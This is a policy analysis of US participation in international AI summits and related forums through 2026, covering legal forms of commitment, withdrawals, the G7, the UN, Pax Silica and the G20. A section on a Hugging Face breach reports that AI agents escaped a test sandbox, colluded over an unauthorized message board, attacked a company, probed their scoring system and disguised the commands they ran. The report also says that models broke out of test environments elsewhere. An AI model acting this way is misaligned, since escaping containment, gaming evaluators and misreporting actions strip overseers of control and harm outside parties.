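- The Tech Prosperity Corps, a new branch of the Peace Corps, would send technical volunteers to help put AI to work in public services.
- CAISI's parent agency would support industry-led standards for AI agents.

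Kratsios said of the infrastructure American companies would build abroad, "They build it; it's yours." Other speakers worried about who would control it afterward. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, argued that every government and hospital using AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", Fortune reported. Four months later, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, which is roughly what Mensch had warned about.

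Kratsios spoke on Friday 20 February, before the leaders' declaration was ready, according to Daily Tribune's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The declaration came out late the next day with US endorsement. MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, noted that the declaration's language on industry-led voluntary measures and policies that enable innovation matched the administration's positions. But in it governments also acknowledged AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, a subject close to one the Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris.

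In his speech, Kratsios had warned countries against joining international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The New Delhi Declaration is voluntary throughout and includes assurances about sovereignty, so it clearly doesn't sacrifice self-determination, but it is harder to explain why it isn't purely symbolic.

The United States also made a more concrete gain on the sidelines when India joined Pax Silica, according to Fortune. Pax Silica is a smaller arrangement led by Washington, closer to the kind of cooperation Kratsios had recommended.

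### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, Trump himself addressed international AI rules. AI had become a major topic at the UN General Assembly after systems escaped human control and company insiders issued warnings, according to Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026).

Speaking there on 22 September, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. He said AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and that he would not stifle it. He also said the United States would lead safely and responsibly, and would watch AI closely through its Department of Justice.

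Earlier that day, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks and said that the leading countries must share information on new dangers. Several American industry leaders had also recently called for a coordinated slowdown. Trump was therefore rejecting a current proposal for international coordination, an idea that some American companies supported.

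By early November, Trump's tone had softened. He said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

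These statements can be reconciled. Trump accepted in November that AI has dangers and that some precautions are reasonable, but he did not say that other countries should help set them. His administration was already asking developers for voluntary early access to their most powerful models. Such a system could count as guardrails without being regulation, at least as Trump uses those words, and the US government can change it without consulting anyone.

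His November remarks may still matter to other governments, because a president who accepts some guardrails is easier to negotiate with than one who accepts none. His condition about China also suggests what he might want in return. But no summit in the series took place that autumn, so his softer tone could not be tested against a new text.

### The record by level of participation

The United States sent a vice president to Paris in 2025, as it had to Bletchley, but it did not endorse the summit's statement, and American officials changed what they asked of other governments. It sent a lower-ranking official to New Delhi, where it endorsed the declaration. The rank of the delegation was therefore a poor guide to American commitment at both the Paris and New Delhi summits.

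Technical participation did not follow endorsement either, as the table below shows.

Biden signed his executive order before anyone had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so the summit can't have caused it, except perhaps by giving the White House a reason to finish it in time. The implementation measures listed below correspond to what governments discussed at each summit, whether or not the summit led to them.

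| Summit | Attendance | Endorsement | Technical participation | Implementation at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Vice President Harris, with Commerce Secretary Raimondo | Yes | Announced a US institute; backed the plan for safety testing | Biden's order, with reporting duties for frontier developers |
| Seoul, 2024 | Vice President Harris, by video | Yes, both main texts | Launched the network of institutes and became its first chair | Voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
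| Paris, 2025 | Vice President Vance | No | Stayed in the network but later lost the chair | No endorsed text to implement; Biden's order already revoked |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Michael Kratsios, White House science and technology director | Yes | Stayed in the renamed network; no longer on the scientific report's panel | Little in the text to implement; export and financing programs overlap with its aims on access |

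## Why a country's participation changes with its government

American participation in the AI summits can change quickly because most of what one president agrees to isn't legally binding, and the next can drop it without anyone's approval. Voters, companies, the president's beliefs, rivalry with China, the agency in charge, the host's wording and sudden events all have some influence on why participation changes and in which direction. An election can change several of these at once.

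### Three legal forms

The United States makes international commitments in three main forms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023).

| Form | Who approves it | How a president leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | With the notice the treaty requires; whether Congress must agree is unsettled |
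| Executive agreement | The president, relying on a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers | With any notice the agreement requires; Congress can set conditions if the agreement rests on a statute |
| Non-binding text | The president or the president's officials | At any time, without notice |

Treaties are the hardest kind of international agreement for the United States to make, and they account for less than 7% of its binding agreements since the World War II era. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) found that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow treaties and other binding agreements. The non-binding AI declarations are therefore an ordinary way for Washington to deal with other governments.

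A president who can make a commitment alone can generally end it alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*. Leaving a non-binding text does not violate international law, although other governments may respond politically. Since about 1900, executive branch officials have held that a president can also leave a treaty without Congress. Some scholars disagree, and the courts have declined to settle the question.

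Two decisions from Trump's first term show that a political commitment is easier to leave than an organization with withdrawal requirements. The Obama administration had treated the Iran nuclear deal as a political commitment, and in May 2018 Trump simply announced that he was leaving it. To leave the World Health Organization, the United States had to give a year's notice and meet its financial commitments, as Brookings explains. President Biden took office before the year was up and canceled the withdrawal, so Trump had to start the process again in 2025.

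A president doesn't even need to leave a summit declaration, and Trump never withdrew from the ones Biden's government had endorsed.

Congress at least hears about more of these texts than it used to. It amended a 1972 law on reporting international agreements, and since September 2023 the executive branch has had to send it "qualifying" non-binding texts every month. Under the State Department's detailed rules (2023), a text qualifies if it could reasonably have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a senator made such a request in April 2025 for the arrangements on detaining deportees in El Salvador, and the administration included the text in its May report.

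The State Department has reported a political understanding on the military use of AI to Congress, so a summit declaration could well qualify too. But the law exempts texts that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. If the National Security Agency agreed with a foreign partner on how to share model tests, Congress might not receive a copy under this law. Congress can read the texts that qualify, but it doesn't vote on them.

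### What presidents and their voters want

The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about who should make the rules for AI. Biden's Commerce Secretary, Raimondo, had hoped that policies would align across the globe. *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (News, 2026) reports that Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that each country's representatives should regulate for their own people. He mainly objected to other countries having a say, so proof that AI is dangerous wouldn't necessarily answer his objection.

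Attacking international bodies can also help politicians. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) explains that some politicians find that talk of leaving appeals to certain voters if they tie it to the national interest.

But voters who dislike global governance don't necessarily like AI. By September 2026 Americans in both parties were worried about data centers taking farmland and water and raising electricity bills. Candidates of both parties were distancing themselves from the projects, while Trump kept supporting them, according to Republic World's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, accepted that AI needed "some guardrails". The administration's position abroad therefore did not simply reflect its voters' views on AI, and the administration had room to change it.

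### What the companies want

Requests from American AI companies don't fully explain why Washington avoids international rules. Vance's warning in Paris that regulation could kill the industry fits that explanation, but the events of September 2026 don't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen.

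At a Security Council meeting later that month, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the council to cooperate on AI's risks, and Kratsios rejected global governance. So the two companies were publicly asking for more international coordination than their government would accept.

Companies seem to have more influence over the practical terms of testing and release than over whether the United States accepts international oversight. However, their public statements show only part of their lobbying, and a chip maker or data center builder may want something quite different from Anthropic.

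### Rivalry with China

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Trump told reporters he would rather not cooperate more deeply on AI because "we're leading by a lot", though he did agree to a hotline for high-risk incidents (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). Members of Congress also worry about losing the lead, and senators at a hearing on 30 September disagreed over whether slowing AI down would hand it to China (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

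Rivalry alone can't explain why American participation changed in 2025, because it predates the change. Biden's officials also wanted to keep authoritarian governments from shaping AI, but they concluded that the United States should write rules with its allies first. Trump concluded that the leading country gives up some of its advantage when it cooperates.

China's endorsement of a summit statement also doesn't seem to determine whether the United States endorses it. China endorsed the statements from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and the United States declined only the Paris one. American officials apparently distinguish between endorsing the same statement as China and giving China access to something.

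### Budgets and the agency in charge

Governments sometimes leave international bodies to save money. After an austerity budget in the early 2010s, Canada left the UN's tourism organization, a tropical timber body and the bureau that oversees world's fairs, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. AI summits have no membership dues, so budget cuts are more likely to affect the technical work, which needs specialists and computing power. A government can therefore keep sending delegations long after it loses the ability to test models.

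The choice of agency probably makes more difference. Under Biden, the Commerce Department, which housed the US institute, had its own stake in the summits. Under Trump, CAISI stayed in the network of institutes while a White House cyber office asked companies to keep new models from the British institute. The two offices have different jobs. CAISI tests models, so it gains from comparing results with other institutes, while the cyber office handles security and worries about who else has the models.

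### The wording the host offers

France had some idea of what the United States wanted in the summit statement. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a RUSI commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cites a report in The Times during the Paris summit that the United States had demanded a statement with no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations.

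If the report is right, France met only the condition on existential risk. The United States endorsed India's text, which came closer because it also left out the UN dialogue, though it still touched on AI's use of energy.

The United States objected to a role for the UN and to environmental language, but it accepted India's text about voluntary measures. India may not have written that text with the United States in mind, but a host that wants American endorsement can learn from the comparison.

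Ó hÉigeartaigh argues instead that future talks should be limited to security risks from the most advanced models and kept separate from discussions of inclusion and wider social harms. He reasons that a narrow agenda would conflict with less of Vance's program and be more likely to win American support. The administration still tests for cyber and biological risks, which gives his argument some support. However, no host has offered it a narrow declaration on frontier risk, and it declined to back the scientific report on such risks. It may prefer to do security work without a joint text.

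### The Hugging Face breach as a political shock

In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh also suggested that a major security incident could make AI risk a higher political priority. One occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools for developers.

OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. More than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* describes an assessment by METR, an evaluation nonprofit, which found that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Their actions appear to have been aimed mainly at learning how the system that scored their performance worked. Some also made it look as if they had run different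 commands.

After OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, members of Congress from both parties responded. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited it when they introduced a bill requiring developers to build "kill switches" into their models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, used it to argue for more resources for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic then reported that its own models had three times broken out of test environments and reached other systems.

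In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 detailed questions. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent his own letter, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. At the hearing on 30 September Hawley asked why developers shouldn't pay for the damage their systems cause. Altman had declined to appear, according to Liu.

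Almost all of this concerned American law and companies. Internationally, the breach was followed by the hotline with China, though no direct evidence shows that the breach caused it, and by firm speeches at the UN against global governance. Concern about agents escaping may also have made Washington more protective, since the request to hold models back from British testers came that same month. Officials who believe that security depends on national control may respond to a shock by sharing less.

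### What research on withdrawals has found

Political scientists have studied how countries leave international organizations, though the results apply only partly to summits. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 488 exits since 1914 among 198 countries and 534 organizations. About 80% were voluntary withdrawals, and in the rest the organization suspended the country. There have been three or four withdrawals a year worldwide, and they haven't become more common. At that rate, with nearly 200 countries, the average country would leave an organization about once every 50 to 65 years.

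Some researchers see withdrawal mostly as a hard form of bargaining. Countries are more likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from those of other members, or when their power is declining and they expect to have less leverage later. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. In 2018, for example, Trump threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for the United States and stayed.

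About half of the countries that leave later return, sometimes because the organization has changed and sometimes because politics at home has.

Research gives less support to the idea that nationalist leaders are the main cause of withdrawal. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between nationalism or populism and withdrawal, and note that many nationalist governments never withdraw. In statistical tests on about 200 withdrawals since 1945, the main factors were diverging preferences and the example of other countries leaving, followed by levels of democracy. Some researchers, however, find that nationalism does play an important part.

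None of these figures measures how much a change of leader raises the odds of an exit. The US record in UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, suggests that a change of leader matters for the United States. The country left under Reagan, returned under George W. Bush, left under Trump, returned under Biden and will leave again on 31 December 2026 under Trump. All three exits came under Republicans, but so did one of the returns. The United States also left the International Labour Organization in 1977 under Carter and the UN's industrial development agency in 1996 under Clinton, both Democrats. The president's party predicts recent American decisions fairly well, and better than it would have fifty years ago.

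The United States also fits the description of an outlier on AI. In September 2026 more than 20 leaders endorsed a call for mandatory independent testing of frontier models, and China supported oversight through the UN. The finding about declining power fits less well, because Trump defends staying out by saying the United States is ahead.

All this research concerns organizations with a treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states, so the data wouldn't include a government skipping an AI summit or declining to endorse its text. Changes in participation are probably much more common at summits than in treaty bodies, because they are much easier to make.

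When a country leaves an international organization, other members don't usually follow, but they are more likely to if the country is powerful. Eight countries left the UN's industrial development agency within five years of Britain's exit in 2012. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 532 organizations and found that withdrawals in general don't cause an organization to collapse, although the departure of founding members can hasten its end. By analogy, an American exit would be more dangerous for the network of AI institutes, which the United States helped found and was the first to chair, than for the summits, which Britain started and other countries host.

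### The Paris climate agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is the clearest case of American participation following elections. The Obama administration treated it as an executive agreement, so the Senate didn't vote on it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025) gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2016 | The United States joins under Obama |
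| 1 June 2017 | Trump announces that it will leave |
| 4 November 2019 | It gives formal notice |
| 4 November 2020 | The withdrawal takes effect |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States rejoins under Biden |
| 27 January 2025 | It gives notice again under Trump |
| 27 January 2026 | The second withdrawal takes effect |

The Paris Agreement doesn't let a country give notice of withdrawal in its first three years as a party, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. These rules delayed Trump's first withdrawal so long that the United States was out for only 107 days before Biden brought it back. When Trump withdrew again, the three years had already passed, so the exit took one year.

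The agreement's legal form therefore delayed the US withdrawal but didn't preserve American policy in the meantime. In his 2025 order, Trump declared that his government would treat the withdrawal as immediate, whatever the agreement required. Other countries mostly carried on, and none had followed the United States in withdrawing by April 2025.

Trump has since gone further by giving notice that the United States will leave the UN climate convention, the 1992 treaty beneath the Paris Agreement. The exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the formal notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). A future president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining the Paris Agreement. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, but whether a president could reuse that approval is untested. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and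 Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, call the law on leaving and reentering treaties a gray zone. A binding treaty can therefore slow a departure but also make it harder to return, whereas a president can rejoin the AI summits just by sending a representative.

### The withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, President Trump told his government to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and many lesser-known bodies, such as a committee on cotton.

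The legal scholar Jean Galbraith points out in *Retreating from Internationalism* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that most of the 66 aren't organizations or treaties. Many are offices inside the UN or informal groups. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only a handful of those on the list. They suggest that the State Department and other agencies may have pushed back to protect places where the United States has a formal voice. The UN University, which published their analysis, is among the 66.

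The administration stayed in the bodies where it has the most power, such as the Security Council and the World Bank. It mainly left smaller bodies that give it less influence and work on subjects it dislikes, such as climate and gender.

The AI summits and the network of institutes aren't on the list. Being informal didn't protect them, because the list includes the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, two loose groupings that also deal with technology. Officials may have valued the AI work, or may have seen no membership or funding to cut. Either way, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration six weeks later, so the administration treated AI as a separate question even while it was withdrawing from many international bodies. But the memorandum left the review open, so the administration could add more names to the list.

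### The Nuclear Security Summits

The AI summits most closely resemble the Nuclear Security Summits, which President Obama proposed in 2009 to keep terrorists from getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016, when the series ended. Like the AI summits, these meetings produced non-binding joint texts and had no permanent secretariat.

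Governments also made individual promises, known as "house gifts", which were much easier to check than the joint texts. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, and shipped out the last of it shortly before the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit in Seoul.

Obama's officials, not Trump, ended the series of nuclear security summits. Before anyone knew who would succeed Obama, they had planned the 2016 meeting as the last. They used it to hand work to bodies that would outlast his presidency. Leaders adopted action plans for five of them, including the UN, Interpol and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Several dozen governments also formed a contact group so that their officials would keep meeting. The IAEA has continued to hold ministerial conferences on nuclear security.

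Some of the work also continued under American law. In 2008 the Senate approved an amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material. Congress passed the legislation needed to implement it in 2015, and the amendment came into force worldwide five weeks after the last summit. A later president could not abandon the amendment as easily as a summit communiqué.

Some of the work faded. Without the summits, heads of government had less reason to announce new promises. Russia had already stayed away in 2016. The United States and Russia jointly led one of the five bodies, which suspended its meetings after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

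The AI summits depend less on the United States than the nuclear security summits did because their hosts rotate, and they continued after the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. But they have no equivalent of the IAEA, which already had staff, a budget and a legal mandate when it took over the nuclear summits' work. If the AI summits stopped, the network of institutes could continue joint tests, but there would be no obvious organization to take over most of the other work.

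### Do administrations decide everything?

The change of president is the best explanation for the US refusal to sign the text in Paris. Biden's government endorsed every text it was offered. Three weeks after he left office, Trump's government refused one that Biden's officials would probably have signed.

The US refused to endorse France's declaration but endorsed India's in New Delhi a year later under the same president, so knowing who is in office isn't enough to predict the answer. The administration had not necessarily changed its mind about governance, which Kratsios had rejected the day before the endorsement. The declaration's wording may not have been the only reason for the different decision. India was also joining Pax Silica and was a large market for the exports Kratsios had come to promote, so the US had more to lose by refusing its declaration than by refusing France's.

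Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement complicates the explanation further, because Keir Starmer's Labour government hadn't turned against AI safety. Its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called losing control of advanced AI a catastrophe to avoid at all costs. The government objected that the statement lacked clarity on global governance and, in words quoted by RUSI, didn't address "harder questions around national security". A government can refuse to sign a declaration because it finds the text too weak, so a missing signature doesn't reveal its politics.

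But the United States may have had different reasons from Britain's. The Americans reportedly wanted less about global institutions, while the British complained of too little clarity about them. Changes of government may also matter in Britain, where, only seven months earlier, Labour had replaced the Conservatives who founded the summit series. Labour did, however, keep the Conservatives' institute and continue to fund it.

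Britain's stated reason for not signing the Paris declaration is also incomplete. A year later, still under Labour, Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains even less on severe risks. Perhaps it didn't want to decline two declarations in a row, or to be absent from one that the United States had joined. It may also have wanted to align with the United States in Paris, which its explanation doesn't rule out.

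Two governments with very different views of AI risk therefore made the same two choices. An administration seems to decide which texts it could accept, and the host's wording and the two countries' wider relationship then affect whether it accepts a particular one. Technical work depends less on these factors, provided nobody senior in the White House objects.

### What makes participation harder to reverse

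A statute is the strongest protection for participation, because a president can't repeal it alone. In December 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. In 2015 it required Obama to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran for review, whether or not the agreement was legally binding.

Congress would find it harder to force a president to attend a summit or endorse its text. The State Department says the Constitution lets the president decide how the executive branch conducts diplomacy, and it has cited only that power as the authority for the non-binding texts it has reported. A law telling CAISI to test frontier models and compare methods with allied institutes would probably have a stronger legal basis, since Congress routinely gives agencies their duties. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Obernolte have an AI oversight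 bill, the FRONTIER Act, so legislating has at least some support in both parties.

Funding helps sustain participation, but less than a statute does. If Congress sets aside money for joint testing, officials have a reason to continue it and the staff to do so, but an administration can still delay. The United States is far behind on its regular UN dues, for example, even though international law requires it to pay them, as Verfassungsblog notes.

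Staff routines are less visible than speeches and often last longer. American testers stayed in the network of institutes after the change of president, probably because their work was useful and attracted little attention. But routines are fragile, and a single White House request interrupted the supply of models to the British institute. Written agreements about who tests a model, and when, would give staff a document to cite when a new official asks why they are sharing it.

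Companies can keep technical participation going if they want their models tested for their own benefit, since outside testers can find flaws before customers or attackers do. Legal liability could make this testing more valuable. A nonprofit is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, though OpenAI calls the case meritless. A developer facing such a suit would want to show that independent experts had examined its model. Foreign institutes could also benefit from this demand, but only where the US government lets companies give them the models. The demand for testing gives companies little reason to care whether the United States endorses the next declaration.

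## The G7, G20, UN and other forums that deal with AI

Governments also discuss AI in several other forums, some older than the summits and some newer. Many have features the summit series lacks, such as fixed membership, funding or a legal mandate. In 2026 the United States was most active in Pax Silica and the G20, where it set the agenda, but it sent only a White House adviser to speak at the UN's new dialogue on AI.

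| Forum | Who takes part | What it has that the summits lack | The United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Fixed members and a reporting system for AI developers | President Trump listed for the Évian summit |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | All 193 member states; 40 experts on the panel | A mandate from the General Assembly and a seat for every country | A White House adviser spoke |
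| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries that signed its founding agreement | A founding agreement and a planned headquarters | Did not sign |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Funding for joint projects | Founder and leader |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Fixed members that include the United States, China and Russia | Host |

### The G7 and its reporting framework

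The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also attends. Like the AI summits, it has no treaty or secretariat. But its leaders meet every year regardless of which subject the host prefers, and it can pass work to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies with a permanent staff.

Japan started the G7's Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, and it led to a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Under a later reporting framework, companies answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. The Seoul commitments have no similar framework, which left nonprofits to compare the companies' safety frameworks. The G7 system is still voluntary and companies describe their own practices, so it makes their promises easier to compare but no more binding.

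G7 countries updated the framework in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that the new version uses more sources of data, and that efforts are under way to make more use of the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents. Without shared categories, one country might count an AI agent's escape from a test as a serious incident while its neighbor doesn't record it. But the leaders' texts from the Évian summit in June did not mention the Hiroshima process.

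France hosted that summit from 15 to 17 June and invited the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. They joined the leaders for a working lunch on the "safe, fast and efficient deployment" of AI, according to the University of Toronto's archive of G7 documents (2026). Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea attended as partner countries. The leaders adopted nine declarations. In one, on protecting children online, they called for age-appropriate chatbots and coordinated action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. The other AI talks were mainly about supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

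A week before the meeting, the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, which cut off every other government attending. President Macron said it was good that US officials recognized the danger of frontier models, but criticized the ban as nationalist, according to SecurityWeek. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an "international forum" where countries could agree on guardrails, and said companies should not be left to handle AI safety alone.

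Stargardter reported for Reuters, in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, that the leaders pledged to coordinate more closely on frontier AI and that Macron expected progress within weeks on wider access to American models. The administration later restored access, though it is unclear how much the allies' complaints influenced that decision. Even so, the G7 gave the allies a chance to complain to the American president within days, when the next AI summit was a year away.

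### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution, and all 193 member states were entitled to attend, whereas the host of an AI summit decides whom to invite. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue's first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Companies, academics and civil society groups also took part.

Before the session, these groups and the governments sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use AI. Most of the other groups put safety first. This fits how the AI summits' agenda widened as more countries attended.

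The United States took part at the working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, spoke for the EU, asking for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warning against a race to the bottom.

A separate scientific panel informs the dialogue. It has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel covers a wider range of subjects than the safety report, with seven areas that include the economy, human rights, the environment and child safety. Its first annual report put the US share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and China's at 15%. It also documented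 links between severe mental health harms and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users.

The co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence. The panel publishes more than once a year, which helps because AI changes quickly. Its first short thematic brief came out on 21 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

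Tanner and colleagues summarize a discussion of the Geneva session that experts held under rules of anonymity. Several experts thought the session was the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. They also pointed out that the mandates don't match. The panel has a three-year term, but the dialogue will meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, unless member states extend it. A UN mandate is more formal than anything behind the AI summits, but it can expire, while the summits continue for as long as somebody offers to host.

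In July the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, launched a commission of about 44 members that brings together heads of state from countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. American companies have evidently kept a place in the UN system while their government shows little interest in using it for AI.

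### China's organization and Pax Silica

China wants to build a permanent body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. The United States skipped the leaders' portion of that summit. At China's annual AI conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai.

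China presents the organization as a way to help countries build their own AI and narrow the "intelligence gap". This appeals to governments that worry about depending on a few American companies, and the June ban on Anthropic's models must have strengthened that appeal. At the same conference, China's planning ministry released a plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including security governance.

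The experts whom Tanner and colleagues summarize were doubtful, noting that few signatories were high-level, that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and that the launch contained no clear commitments. They suggested that China has done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. A founding agreement would still give the organization the continuity that the AI summits lack, if its members give it staff and work to do.

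The United States started its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. The State Department runs the group, which aims to secure the supply of computer chips, AI and rare earths, the metals used in much electronic equipment.

Its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, raised the number of signatories to 24 by adding ten partners: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than a dozen affiliated countries took part. The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favor of a pro-growth approach to AI.

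Unlike the AI summits, Pax Silica also has some funding. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, using money Congress originally provided under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chipmaking. The department plans a digital platform that records where a shipment came from and who handled it, so that customs officers can clear trusted cargoes of chips and minerals faster. Panama's ports and customs authorities will try it first, and other members could join later if it works.

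Pax Silica deals with who supplies the hardware and who can buy it. It does not cover testing models or limiting dangerous capabilities. Several of the experts questioned what it offers its members, since it has no public framework or roadmap and its funding is small for its ambitions. They also worried that Pax Silica and the Chinese organization would together turn AI governance into a choice between two camps.

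### What G20 ministers agreed in North Carolina

The G20 includes both camps. It cannot compel its members, but leaders of the largest economies meet there every year and have sometimes created lasting institutions without a treaty. In 2009, with Gordon Brown of Britain as chair, they set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial regulation after the banking crisis.

The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and has used it to promote its own approach to AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, hosted ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Sam Altman and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, attended, and Elon Musk spoke by video. Lutnick's and Kratsios's offices were competing for control of the administration's AI policy at the time, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy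 against G20 backdrop* (2026).

Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that, according to a White House official speaking before the G20 meeting, Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. The meeting produced a document called the Carolina Principles. When it ended, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard described the document as calling on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI.

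The published text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), contains no such sentence. It does not even mention AI by name, only "emerging technologies". It has 24 points in three parts, on research, commercialization and adoption, and each part opens with the words "We aim to". The passages closest to the reported advice are in the third part, where ministers aim to:

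- apply the existing rules for each sector, "where appropriate";
- focus any new regulation on matters that existing law can't adequately address, and avoid duplicating protections;
- take into account what people lose when a technology arrives late or not at all.

A government that followed these points would hesitate to create an AI regulator, but it could still create one if it found a gap in its laws. Supporters of frontier regulation would argue that existing laws don't adequately cover AI agents that break out of tests.

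There are two likely reasons the reports differ from the text. Kratsios did not give reporters a copy on the first day, according to The Straits Times' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G-20 tech meeting*, so they may have relied on what officials told them. Other governments may also have had the stronger language removed. Canada had signaled it would argue for public trust and safety as well as innovation, and Lutnick said that reaching agreement took an "enormous amount of work".

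Washington did get a sentence that closely matches Kratsios's position. Ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", though the same sentence allows for "engagement in international discussions".

The accompanying statement by the G20 ministers does discuss AI, mostly skills, intellectual property, standards and the use of AI in public services. The ministers affirm that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had asked them to set up safety tests for AI systems, but neither text proposes any.

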